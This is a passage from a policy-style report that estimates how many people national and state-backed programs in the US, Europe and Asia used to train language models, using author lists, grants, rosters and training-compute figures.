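Very few of the 92 seem to be training a large general model. The BASE team has six groups, which work on AI agents, data preparation, evaluation, safety, keeping scientific models up to date, and multimodal reasoning. Only the multimodal group, with eight people, is building a general reasoning model, called PRISM, which scientists will be able to question about several kinds of data at once. The department gives no parameter count or training compute for PRISM, so the group could be pretraining it from scratch or building on an existing model.

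Some of the others train models of a different kind. ModCon supports "model teams" at the laboratories, and the Department of Energy's *ModCon* (2026) lists 16 early ones, on subjects such as combustion, the power grid, nuclear reactors and particle accelerators. One of them plans a foundation model for nuclear fusion, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *ModCon*. The best-practices team asked model teams what they most needed from AI, and only some answered. Seven wanted surrogates, which are fast approximations of slow scientific simulations, and five wanted help writing code. Pretraining a language model was not among the needs listed.

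At least nine of AuroraGPT's 18 leaders appear in the April slides, but not Foreman and Vishwanath, who led its training. The nine, including Stevens, now work on agents, data, best practices, partnerships and PRISM, which has two of them. The absence of the two training leads does not show that Argonne has stopped training language models, since they may be busy with AuroraGPT. But the laboratories have not made ModCon into a larger version of AuroraGPT.

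Later announcements also suggest that a count of everyone on Genesis projects would be very large but have little to do with how many people can pretrain a language model. Executive Gov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026) describes the first package of resources from ModCon and its partner cloud service, released in October 2026, as guidance and workflows for people who use AI coding tools. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) puts the first year's total at 297 projects. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne to Lead AI Research Projects* lists flood forecasts, quantum sensors and digital models of nuclear fuel recycling among those Argonne leads.

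### How the laboratories use commercial models

The laboratories have less need to train a general model because they can get better ones from companies. The Department of Energy's April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*, describes versions of frontier models tuned for the department's own work and agents that run on "the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry". FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that in July officials demonstrated a platform where researchers can pick a commercial model and start using it without a separate purchase.

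By April, the department had signed memoranda of understanding with 26 partners, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The consortium had about 40 members in July and about 70 by the mission's first anniversary in November, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. In October, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) valued the companies' contributions at $2.4 billion, and the November figure was $2.5 billion. Most of this seems to be in kind, as computing, access to models and prepaid use. The total is more than five times the $468 million that Senate appropriators proposed for the department's Genesis work in fiscal 2027, although companies may be valuing their products generously and spreading their contributions over several years.

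Laboratories still have reason to run models themselves, because a company can change or withdraw a commercial model without notice, which makes experiments hard to repeat. Argonne therefore offers researchers about 30 models on its own computers. In September 2025, four of these were versions of AuroraGPT, and nearly all the others came from companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. ModCon's agents group has run one of Meta's models on 2,048 nodes of Aurora for 35 minutes. That is 32 times as many nodes as Argonne used to train AuroraGPT-7B, though for a much shorter time.

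The department also turned to a company for its new open model for science. In July 2026 it announced Genesis-Science-1 with Arcee AI (2026), a small American developer. Arcee will find the computing, prepare the data, and do the pretraining and post-training. Scientists at the national laboratories will supply material, set research tasks and judge the results. *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the department plans to invite new contributions about every three months. Arcee has promised to credit contributors in its technical report, so the list of names will include both people who trained the model and people who only sent in a dataset or a few test questions.

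This division of labour gives the government plenty of people who can test a model and apply it to science, but little experience in pretraining one. A state-run frontier program would need to recruit people with that experience, unless the government directed a commercial laboratory to do the work.

Computing may become less of a limit, because Argonne is looking for partners to build a centre with 100,000 GPUs, about as many as OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that Nvidia has agreed to supply chips and that the first phase would need at least $6 billion of private money over 18 months. The centre is still a proposal, and companies or universities could reserve part of it. If Argonne used it to train a frontier model, it would first have to find many of the people, because the AuroraGPT and ModCon charts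 name only two leaders for pretraining.

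## What grant records and contributor lists show about European public models

Unlike AuroraGPT's records, those of European public programs usually name more people than trained the model. European governments have mostly funded consortia of universities, companies and supercomputing centres, which publish long lists of contributors or partners. Many of the people involved spent only a small part of their time on the model.

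### Who made Apertus

Switzerland's Apertus is the best documented of these models. Two public universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which runs the Alps supercomputer. The technical report, *Apertus*, has 102 authors in four groups.

| Group | EPFL or ETH Zurich | CSCS | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
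| Leads | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Core team | 17 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Contributors | 49 | 13 | 8 | 70 |
| Advisors | 8 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| All | 77 | 15 | 10 | 102 |

The ten people from elsewhere work at other Swiss universities, an Austrian research institute and the law firm Vischer, which supplied two of the advisors.

Of the 17 core team members, eight worked on pretraining, eight on post-training, and one only on pretraining data. None of the 102 authors is listed under both pretraining and post-training. The first Falcon team was much less specialised.

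Four of the 12 people listed for pretraining were outside the core team. Two of them, Matteo Pagliardini and Andrei Semenov, had written separate papers on optimizers, and the team trained Apertus with the optimizer from Pagliardini's paper. They may be listed more for that research than for running the job. The 25 names under pretraining data should also be read with care, because the report marks only two of them as key contributors, Bettina Messmer and Vinko Sabolčec, who both belong to the core team.

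All 15 people from CSCS are listed under infrastructure. Apertus was the largest job anyone had run on Alps. Mismatched versions of the communication software slowed traffic between chips, a bug in the GPU driver made speeds unpredictable, and an error in Linux crashed some nodes. The engineers fixed or worked around all three faults, partly with help from suppliers. Schlag (2026), in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, credits "a large team at CSCS" with building and maintaining Alps, in collaboration with Nvidia and the manufacturer HPE, so the 15 people listed are probably only the staff who worked most closely with the model's developers.

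CSCS also automated much of the supervision. Something failed every few hours, so the software saved a copy of the model every 250 training steps, and each job, once it had started properly, queued the next one. Spare nodes were available to replace broken ones.

The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives a training compute of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the team's more detailed count gives 6.74 × 10²⁴. The team's figure is 1.8 times that of Falcon 180B, about a third of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-4, and about 1/74 of the estimate for Grok 4.

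The team used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 GPUs in Alps. At the reported 723 tokens per second per GPU, 4,096 GPUs would process 15 trillion tokens in 59 days. The team estimated 90 days with overheads, so it expected to lose about a third of that time to failures, restarts and other delays.

### How much labour Apertus took

Imanol Schlag, one of the three leads, estimated that about 20 research staff were "substantially focused" on the project over six months and that about 80 others gave it less time (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *Rewiring Democracy Now*). The author list has similar numbers, with 20 people as leads or core members (three and 17, respectively) and 82 as contributors or advisors. This suggests that the groups on the list reflect how much people worked, although Schlag may have taken his numbers from it.

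If 20 of the Apertus contributors worked full time for six months, they would have put in 10 person-years. If the other 80 gave between a tenth and a quarter of their time over the same period, they would have added 4 to 10 more. The total would be about 14 to 20 person-years, compared with at most 13 for the first Falcon team.

The real total is probably higher, because the six months leave out earlier research. Members of the team had already developed an activation function (the part of a network that decides how strongly each unit responds) and a post-training method that Apertus uses. They also ran experiments at 1 and 3 billion parameters to test the design, which made training 30 to 40 percent more efficient. Schlag told Sanders and Schneier that the project used perhaps 10 million GPU hours in all, including 6 million for the final run. CSCS had been adapting Alps to machine learning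 since 2023, and the estimate excludes that labour too.

Apertus has a small permanent engineering team. Its website lists five research engineers: one for pretraining, two for post-training, one for applications and one for community outreach. It also lists 16 students, more than 30 collaborators at university laboratories and "several full-time employees" at CSCS. The page gives no total for full-time staff. The count of five engineers is probably the closest available figure, but it leaves out the doctoral students and postdocs who lead parts of the work.

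Turnover in the Swiss program has been high. Only three of the 21 engineers and students named as current members co-wrote the 2025 report. The website lists three research engineers who have worked on pretraining, and two of them have left, one for Nvidia. The project may have kept more experience than this suggests, because many of the people who wrote the report belong to university laboratories, and the website's list does not name those collaborators. Still, the program, like TII, has had to replace people with rare skills soon after a large run.

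CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 on 24 July 2026, with the same three leads, but gave no headcount. The new version handles images and audio as well as text. Schlag's slides describe it as a continuation of the first training run with trillions of extra tokens. For the 70-billion-parameter model, each extra trillion takes about 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a sixteenth of the compute used in the original run. An upgrade like this needs little pretraining labour. Most of the students on the team page work on audio, images, reinforcement learning or testing, and none lists pretraining as their subject.

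The Apertus team is not trying to reach the frontier. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, quotes a Swiss AI company's estimate that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. The team plans to train version 2.0, due in 2027, at a larger scale on the same supercomputer. Because the record covers a mid-sized run by about 20 focused researchers, it doesn't show how many more they would need to catch up.

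### What Apertus cost

The Swiss program paid far more for computing than for labour. Sanders and Schneier value the machine time at between $36 million (6 million GPU hours at $6 each) and $100 million (10 million hours at $10 each). CSCS used its own machine, so it did not pay those prices, which are roughly what a commercial customer might have paid.

At €90,000 per person-year, 14 to 20 person-years would cost €1.3 million to €1.8 million. Swiss salaries are high, but even at twice that rate the labour would cost no more than €3.6 million, about a tenth of the lowest estimate for the computing. A state could hide a payroll of that size in the budget of almost any large laboratory, but the chips, or the bill for renting them, would be much harder to hide.

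No official total cost for Apertus seems to be public. According to the model's launch statement, CSCS contributed more than 10 million GPU hours and the ETH Board, which oversees the federal institutes, provided funding; partners such as the telecommunications company Swisscom also contributed. In a December 2025 article also called *Apertus*, Stéphane Herzog quotes a journalist who complained that the institutes had spent ten million Swiss francs on the model. It is unclear from the quotation whether that includes machine time, so the figure is not a sound basis for estimating staff.

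### BLOOM's authors and engineers

BLOOM, an earlier European project that the BigScience research collaboration released in 2022, had a much longer author list. Its entry in the *Apertus* bibliography lists more than 300 authors.

*BLOOM* (2022) groups its contributors by the work they did. It lists 22 people under architecture and objective, 28 under engineering, and more than 35 under evaluation and interpretability. Four people are in both of the first two groups, so 46 people designed the model or did the engineering. The engineering group is less than a tenth of the authors.

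Even 28 is probably too high for the team that ran the training. The engineering group includes Mohammad Shoeybi and Jared Casper, who co-wrote Megatron-LM, the Nvidia software for training large models that the Apertus team later adapted. BigScience had good reason to credit people who wrote or supported its tools, but they did not necessarily monitor the run. The list does not separate the two kinds of work, so it gives only an upper limit of about 28 engineers.

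The collaboration also gave people experience that other programs could use. Julien Launay and Daniel Hesslow, who went on to pretrain Falcon 180B, are listed under architecture and objective, not engineering. A list of engineers alone would therefore have omitted two people who could run a very large training job a year later. María Grandury, a BLOOM author, later worked on post-training and evaluation for Apertus. Published lists like these could be a starting point for a government looking for experienced staff, or for an inspector checking which specialists had stopped publishing.

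### Turning the OpenEuroLLM grant into people

OpenEuroLLM is a consortium planning to build open models for European languages. Charles University in Prague coordinates it and AMD Silo AI, a Finnish company, co-leads it, according to *Open LLMs for transparent AI in Europe*, a statement from LUMI, one of the supercomputers involved. Its 20 partners include companies, research institutions and computing centres. It has not yet published a technical report on a large model, so its funding is the best clue to its staffing.

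The project's budget is usually given as €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million comes from the European Union's Digital Europe Programme. A budget can be converted into full-time equivalents. Multiplying it by the share spent on staff gives the wage bill. Dividing the wage bill by the yearly cost of one person, including employer contributions, gives person-years, and dividing those by the project's length in years gives the average number of full-time staff.

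If 70 percent of the budget pays for staff, each person costs €90,000 a year and the project lasts three years:

37.4 million × 0.7 ÷ 90,000 ÷ 3 ≈ 97 FTE

All three inputs are assumptions or reported figures, and the result changes a good deal with the first two.

| Share spent on staff | €70,000 per person-year | €90,000 per person-year | €120,000 per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 89 FTE | 69 FTE | 52 FTE |
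| 70 percent | 125 FTE | 97 FTE | 73 FTE |
| 80 percent | 142 FTE | 111 FTE | 83 FTE |

The lower figures are more likely if the project hires experienced engineers, who cost more than doctoral students. Partners may also cover part of the total with staff they already employ. If only the €20.6 million from the European Union paid for additional staff, the middle assumptions would give 53 FTE instead of 97.

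A record of person-months would be a better source, because European research budgets usually allocate each partner's working time in that unit. An average of 97 FTE over three years is about 3,500 person-months. If the partners had planned 2,000 person-months, the true average would be 56 FTE, and the assumptions about cost or staff share would be wrong. OpenEuroLLM does not seem to have published its total, so the budget supports only a rough estimate of 50 to 140 FTE.

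The conversion also fails if the budget includes computing. Sanders and Schneier's lowest figure for Apertus is $36 million. Applying the same 70 percent to that figure, and treating dollars as euros for simplicity, gives 280 person-years, at least 14 times the labour that Schlag's estimate implies. The method suits OpenEuroLLM better because the consortium gets most of its machine time through separate allocations. AI Sweden, one of the partners, announced in December 2025 that the project had received 10 million GPU hours on European supercomputers.

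The 97 FTE are spread over 20 organisations, an average of about five each, and their work includes collecting data, building evaluation tools and making software run on different supercomputers, so 97 is not the size of a training team. Some time presumably also goes to coordination and reporting. In a review of the first year by the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German research institute, the coordinator Jan Hajič credited the results to "especially the core partners". The review does not give the number of core partners, but his remark suggests that the partners did not all contribute equally.

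In its first year, the consortium trained small reference models with 2 billion parameters, some on 100 billion tokens and others on what appears to be 4 trillion. Training one of these models on 4 trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/140 of the compute used for Apertus. If its average of 97 FTE held that year, the consortium used five to seven times as much labour over the year as the Swiss team used in six months.

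The consortium was not necessarily less able. It trained many models to find the best mixture of languages, prepared reusable datasets, and wrote software for several machines to avoid depending on one. Hajič named computing for the final models as the main remaining challenge, which more staff would not have solved.

The allocation of 10 million GPU hours could support a much bigger model. It would provide about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the efficiency the Apertus team achieved with newer chips, or about 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the speed TII measured on older A100 chips. The consortium will divide the hours among several models and experiments, so the largest run will use less compute than either estimate. The consortium planned to release an 8-billion-parameter model before attempting a larger one.

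EuroLLM, a separate project with a similar name, began with a much smaller group. The paper on its first model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, lists 15 authors (Martins, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024, *EuroLLM*). Eight give an affiliation with Unbabel, a translation company, and the rest are at universities, research institutes and other companies. According to Science|Business, the project used a European research grant and a supercomputing grant. A company employs many of the people working on this state-backed program, as LightOn did for the first Falcon.

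### Salamandra and ALIA in Spain

Spain comes closest to running a program with a single public employer. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a public research centre, trained the Salamandra models from scratch on its own MareNostrum 5 machine. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) lists the centre's Language Technologies Unit as its author, so the title page shows which unit did the work but not how many people were involved.

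The report does show which jobs the unit had to fill. The unit built separate pipelines for web pages and for curated sources such as existing text collections, covering 35 European languages and computer code. It also designed a tokenizer, adapted the training to the supercomputer, taught the models to follow instructions, tried adding images, and tested for bias and unsafe answers. It left training on human preferences, a common part of post-training, for later, so it may have needed fewer people for post-training than the Swiss team, which lists 35.

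The largest Salamandra model has 40 billion parameters. It would have needed about 28 trillion training tokens, nearly twice as many as the Swiss model Apertus, to match Apertus's training compute.

The centre that trained Salamandra also trained ALIA, which Spain first released in January 2025. Sanders and Schneier describe ALIA as a public model specialised in the country's co-official languages, with an improved version released in December 2025 after "a rocky initial reception". A headcount for either model would probably include many of the people who worked on the other. The centre also participates in OpenEuroLLM, according to the European Commission's *OpenEuroLLM*, so adding up the staff of all three programs could count the same researcher three times.

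The Spanish arrangement is better suited to secrecy than the others because a centre that both employs the trainers and operates the machine needs no contract with a cloud company or another university. But MareNostrum 5 also serves outside projects, including OpenEuroLLM, and the machine's other users would notice a very large job, just as Aurora's would.

### Why the lists are longer than the training teams

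The European records differ in what they count, and only two of the programs publish enough to compare a training group with the whole.

| Program | Widest published count | Closest count of the training group |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 102 authors | 17 in the core team, 12 on pretraining |
| BLOOM | More than 300 authors | 28 in engineering |
| OpenEuroLLM | 20 partners, perhaps 50 to 140 FTE | Not published |
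| EuroLLM, first model | 15 authors | Not separated |

One in six Apertus authors belongs to the core team, and about one in nine worked on pretraining. These shares depend partly on how easily the work can be divided. Pretraining is much harder to divide than preparing multilingual text, which can occupy as many people as there are languages to check. The Apertus team used 1,811 languages in pretraining and 149 in post-training.

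Public programs also do work that isn't needed to build a capable model. The Apertus team removed text from websites that had opted out of AI training, including older copies of those sites. It also took legal advice, wrote a charter of Swiss values for the model to follow, and surveyed about 140 residents on whether they agreed with it. These tasks add people to the contributor list but do little to make the model more capable, and removing the opted-out text may make it slightly less so.

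Teaching also makes the contributor lists longer. Schlag's slides list training the next generation as one reason to build a national model, and a student can learn a lot from a small task that an experienced engineer would finish in a few days. Universities also have an incentive to share credit widely, because adding authors requires no extra funding and helps researchers' careers. Schlag told Sanders and Schneier that much of the work of maintaining a public model does not lead to publications or count towards tenure, which may be why the project now employs engineers for some of it.

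Funding can add whole organisations to a project. OpenEuroLLM includes the computing centres whose machines it uses, as well as groups that know particular languages. Each partner needs someone to manage its share of the grant, even if it contributes little to the training. A government with one suitable supercomputer and no need to satisfy several countries could avoid most of these additions.

A secret program could drop the lawyers, most of the languages and the students, but it would still need people to run the machine. The Apertus report lists more people from CSCS than people who worked on pretraining, and at its peak the training job used nearly 40 percent of the Alps supercomputer. Ibrahim reports that allocating so much public computing to one model has caused some debate in Switzerland, so people well outside the project knew about it.

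## What rosters and official statements show about state laboratories in Asia

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a public research institute in China, lists 177 people on each of two recent reports, compared with 102 for Apertus. Companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek make China's best-known open models, but public laboratories are the closest visible thing China has to a large state-run program.

### Who made Shanghai's models

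The laboratory began with general language models and now concentrates on models for science. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes models with up to 20 billion parameters that the team pretrained from scratch. *Intern-S1* (2025) and *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describe two much larger models, which also handle images and measurements such as seismic waves. The team used continued pretraining for these two, which means training a finished model further on new data.

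| Model | Starting point | Active parameters | New tokens | Training compute of that stage (FLOP) | Names listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 (2024) | None | 20 billion | About 3 trillion | 3.6 × 10²³ | 100 |
| Intern-S1 (2025) | Alibaba's Qwen3 | 28 billion | 5 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 177 |
| Intern-S1-Pro (2026) | Intern-S1 | 22 billion | 6 trillion | 7.9 × 10²³ | 177 |

The InternLM2 figure in the table is a rough estimate that assumes one pass through all the training text. Cai and colleagues report about 13.5 terabytes of text, which would be 3 trillion tokens at 4.5 bytes each. The Intern-S1 figure may be a little high because the 28 billion active parameters seem to include a 6-billion-parameter image encoder that does not process plain text. Without the encoder, the same training would take 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

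Intern-S1-Pro has a trillion parameters, and the laboratory described it as the largest open model of its kind, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). But it is a mixture-of-experts model, and each token uses only eight of its 512 experts. The team made it by copying the experts in Intern-S1 and training the copies until they differed from one another. The new model was four times as large as Intern-S1, but the new training took slightly less compute than the previous stage. The two stages together used about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the total for Falcon 180B, which had 14 authors.

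The Shanghai lists are probably so long because the projects involved many kinds of work. For Intern-S1, the team searched the web for scientific pages and raised the share of relevant text from about 2 percent to more than half. It also built a system that divides the pages of scientific PDFs between low-compute and high-compute text-extraction tools, and prepared more than 1,000 kinds of task for reinforcement learning. For Intern-S1-Pro, it produced about 270 billion tokens of captions for scientific images. The laboratory also writes its own software for training, running and testing models. Most of this work doesn't require someone who can run a large pretraining job.

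Both lists are alphabetical and give no roles, so outsiders cannot tell from them who worked on pretraining. If the share was one in nine, as it was for Apertus, about 20 people worked on it, but the laboratory may divide its work differently.

The amount of labour is just as uncertain, because the Shanghai list is consistent with either full-time or part-time work. If all 177 people worked full time for six months, they put in about 89 person-years. If each gave a fifth of their time over the same period, they put in about 18, which is within the range estimated for Apertus.

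The two 177-name lists, published about seven months apart, share only 94 names. Half of the 100 InternLM2 authors are on at least one of the later lists, and 34 are on both. The three reports together name about 310 people. This total is approximate because people can share a name. "Xiangyu Zhao" appears twice on the Intern-S1 list, which could be a mistake or two researchers. The laboratory has kept more of its early staff than TII did after the first Falcon models. Even so, far more people than the 177 on the latest list know how it trains models.

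### What companies supplied

The InternLM2 title page lists SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, alongside Shanghai AI Laboratory and two universities. It does not match authors to institutions, so the number who worked for SenseTime is unknown. The title pages of the two Intern-S1 reports list only the laboratory. TII's Falcon reports similarly stopped listing LightOn.

Other evidence also suggests overlap with SenseTime. Tang Xiao'ou, the laboratory's director in 2021, had founded the company, according to Shanghai AI Laboratory's recruitment brochure *全球校园招聘正式启动* (2021). Conghui He, a team leader whose name is on all three author lists, received SenseTime team awards in 2021 and 2023, according to OpenDataLab's *Faculty & Researchers*. The awards suggest that he worked for or with the company while the laboratory was building its early models, but they don't prove that SenseTime paid his salary.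 If company engineers worked at the laboratory, their managers at SenseTime presumably knew roughly what they were doing there.

Alibaba had already published the finished Qwen3 model, so the laboratory could use the work of Alibaba's pretraining staff without hiring or contacting them.

Peng Cheng Laboratory, which The Wire China describes as government-funded, worked with Huawei on *PanGu-α* (2021), an early Chinese language model with up to 200 billion parameters, and relied on the company for hardware. *Psy-LLM* (2023), a paper on using language models for mental health support, reports that the developers trained PanGu on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend processors with a corpus of 1.1 terabytes. Calculating the training compute would also require the number of training tokens or the length of the run. The project used software that automatically divides a model among processors, which saves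 specialists from doing that work. Some Huawei engineers must have known about the run, since few people outside the company could have fixed faults in its chips.

PanGu-α is too old to show how Peng Cheng Laboratory would staff a large model now. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another large public laboratory, has more recent work, including *Emu3.5* (2025), which describes a model that can generate images. Building such a model takes image specialists whom a language model team would not need. There is little evidence on staffing at either laboratory, so an estimate for China has to rely mainly on evidence from Shanghai.

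### Starting from another developer's model

Continued pretraining is common in smaller national programs because it lets them use their computing power on local languages instead of teaching a model English, mathematics and code again. AI Singapore, a program based at the National University of Singapore, uses it to make the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival model, reports that AI Singapore has built on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. India's BharatGen program instead trained PARAM-1, a model with 2.9 billion parameters, from scratch on Hindi and English.

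India's *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (Pundalik, Sawarkar et al., 2025) lists 22 authors, while Singapore's *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen et al., 2025) lists 31. The Singaporean project had more to do in some respects, since SEA-LION models have covered up to 11 languages and the team has adapted several base models. The comparison shows that continued pretraining doesn't necessarily make a team smaller, but it doesn't show that the method takes more people, because neither list gives roles or hours.

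Starting from an existing model changes which people a team needs. A team starting from scratch has to choose an architecture, design a tokenizer and manage early training, when a bad setting can ruin the run. A team that downloads a finished model can skip this work and hire people who know the languages and can clean the data. It still needs engineers who can train on many chips, but for a shorter run. *OpenSeal* lists about 500 billion training tokens for a Gemma-based SEA-LION. If the base was the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the training took about 8.1 × 10²² FLOP, roughly as much as AuroraGPT-7B. Training a model of the same size from scratch on 10 trillion tokens would take 20 times as much compute.

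A team that builds on an existing model saves labour but can inherit its limitations. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes a version built on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models, that keeps Nemotron's tokenizer. Khmer, Lao and Tamil text takes up substantially more tokens than it did with earlier SEA-LION tokenizers, so the model needs more computing to process the same sentence. The developers acknowledge that this may limit the benefit of adding more text in those languages. A new tokenizer might solve the problem, but someone would have to design it, and the model would need more training to adjust to it.

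The Shanghai laboratory named 100 people when it trained InternLM2 from scratch and 177 when it started from Qwen3. It seems to have used the extra people for scientific data, images and post-training. Its more recent paper, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), describes a model with 397 billion parameters and again includes continued pretraining. For post-training, the team had Intern-S1-Pro and other open models write worked solutions, which language models and human experts then checked. Older models can therefore replace some of the people who would otherwise write examples.

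An agreement that limited only new training would not cover all the compute behind a model built on earlier ones. Inspectors who measured only the last stage of Intern-S1-Pro would find about 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP. They would miss the similar amount that the laboratory had already used on Intern-S1, and everything Alibaba used on Qwen3.

### South Korea's company teams

South Korea's programs are state-backed because the government pays companies to train its national models. The Ministry of Science and ICT organises the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, a contest in which company-led teams receive support through a "GPU track" and a "data track". Two public agencies, one for the IT industry and one for data, manage the support.

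SK Telecom, a telephone company, has published the clearest staff list, in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The list groups contributors by function and marks those who have changed affiliation since doing the work. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes the first model in the series, a mixture of experts with 519 billion parameters that the company trained from scratch.

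| Group | People named | Since moved |
|---|---|---|
| Model engineering | 18 | 1 |
| Data engineering | 20 | 4 |
| Computing infrastructure | 2 | 0 |
| Business and compliance | 3 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 5 |

No name appears in more than one group, so the groups contain 43 different people. There are 18 model engineers, about as many as the 17 people in the Apertus core team, although some of the engineers may have worked only on post-training. The data group is slightly larger than the model group, even though the project had a separate government grant for data.

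Two people could not have watched a long training job around the clock, so the list almost certainly leaves out data-centre staff. It may also leave out people at the public agencies who knew what the grants were for.

Five of the 43 people, four of them data engineers, had left the company by the time the report came out in August 2026. Without the marks showing this, a reader would probably assume that all 43 still worked there.

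Upstage, a Korean AI company that also received support from both tracks, gives a better idea of who gets left off an author list. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) thanks 11 colleagues whose support was "instrumental" to the model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) thanks five, including two of the 11. A consortium also supported the company. Lablup compressed the finished model to run on less hardware, Flitto built large training datasets, and other members helped with evaluation and finding users. Four universities, two of them American, collaborated on the research.

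If the ministry wanted Korean industry to use the models, it had good reason to include so many organisations. A covert program would not need companies to promote the model to customers, and it could hardly include American universities. It would still need people to prepare the data. In Upstage's case, another company's staff did part of that work.

### How far to trust the headcounts

The largest official number in Asia is easy to mistake for the size of a training team. *LLM-jp* (2024) reports that LLM-jp, a Japanese project that started in May 2023, had "more than 1,500 participants from academia and industry" a year later. Participants can attend monthly study groups in person or online, and many may do little else. If 1,500 people each attended one two-hour meeting a month, they would spend 36,000 hours a year on the project. That is 20 FTE at 1,800 working hours a year, and none of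 it would be spent on training a model. The people who prepare the data and run the training would be additional, and the participant total doesn't show how many there are.

A list of organisations can also leave a team's size unclear. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes four main participants in Fugaku-LLM, which Japanese researchers trained on about 380 billion tokens using a public supercomputer. Tokyo Institute of Technology oversaw the project, the national research institute RIKEN worked on dividing the training among processors, Nagoya University contributed expertise in applied AI, and the company CyberAgent supplied Japanese data. The description does not include how many people each organisation assigned.

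Even a full staff total for Shanghai AI Laboratory would be hard to interpret. The 2021 brochure describes agreements with seven universities that let researchers hold posts at both the laboratory and a university. Tang, who directed the laboratory, was also a professor in Hong Kong, a deputy head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen and the founder of SenseTime. Adding up the staff of all four organisations could count him four times, while a total based only on the laboratory's payroll might leave out professors paid by their universities.

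Students and interns also make team size harder to determine. In 2025 the laboratory offered full-time jobs to that year's graduates and internships that could lead to full-time jobs to students graduating in 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI lab launches 2025 spring campus recruitment* (2025). An intern who spent a few months on Intern-S1 and was named as a contributor might join the permanent staff after graduating or might leave, and the published list would be the same either way.

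Recruitment figures give only a loose idea of scale. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *上海人工智能实验室2026届全球校招开启* advertises more than 100 positions for recent and upcoming graduates, in product work, operations and support as well as algorithms and engineering. The laboratory may hire several people for one position and nobody for another, so this is not a count of new staff.

Outside databases are also incomplete. LLMpeople's *Shanghai AI Laboratory* lists 91 researchers and omits at least two-thirds of the people named in just three of the laboratory's reports.

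## How state teams compare with commercial laboratories

Companies' contributor lists vary in length about as much as those of state programs. In 2023, Meta credited 14 people with its first LLaMA model, and TII credited 14 with Falcon. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, credited about 200 people with a model that took slightly less compute than Falcon 180B. DeepSeek probably also used several times as much labour as the public teams did at similar compute, and its model was better. The records provide much less evidence of how many people a frontier run needs, because none of these state programs has attempted one.

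### The lists side by side

Company reports differ in whom they credit. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists about 150 people under research and engineering, 31 under data annotation and 18 under business and compliance. Nvidia's *Nemotron-H* (2025) names 70 different people in four groups (data, architecture, inference and the number format used in training) and marks 22 of them as core contributors. The bibliography of *Apertus* includes full author lists for other companies' models, including Meta's first two LLaMA generations and Alibaba's Qwen3.

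The table puts these beside the main state programs. A dash marks a figure that is missing or too uncertain to use.

| Model | Trained by | Training compute (FLOP) | People named | Core or training group | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | BigScience collaboration | — | More than 300 | 28 in engineering | Everyone credited |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | TII with LightOn | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 14 | 3 on pretraining | Authors |
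| InternLM2 (2024) | Shanghai AI Laboratory and partners | 3.6 × 10²³ | 100 | — | Authors |
| AuroraGPT-7B (2025) | Argonne | 8.4 × 10²² | 27 | 2 leaders of training | People named on slides and one paper |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Swiss universities and CSCS | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 102 | 17 in the core team | Everyone credited, including advisors |
| Intern-S1-Pro (2026) | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 1.6 × 10²⁴, excluding Qwen3 | 177 | — | Names without roles |
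| Mula-7B (2026) | Intel, on Argonne's machine | 3.1 × 10²² | 4 | 4 | Authors |
| A.X K2 (2026) | SK Telecom, with state support | — | 43 | 18 model engineers | Everyone credited |
| LLaMA (2023) | Meta | At most 8.4 × 10²³ | 14 | — | Authors |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Meta | 8.4 × 10²³ | 68 | — | Authors |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | DeepSeek | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 200 | About 150 in research and engineering | Everyone credited, including annotators and business staff |
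| Qwen3 (2025) | Alibaba | — | 60 | — | Authors |
| Nemotron-H (2025) | Nvidia | — | At least 70 | At least 22 core contributors | Four groups of contributors |

The Meta figures come from Almazrouei and colleagues, who describe LLaMA models with up to 70 billion parameters, trained on up to 2 trillion tokens.

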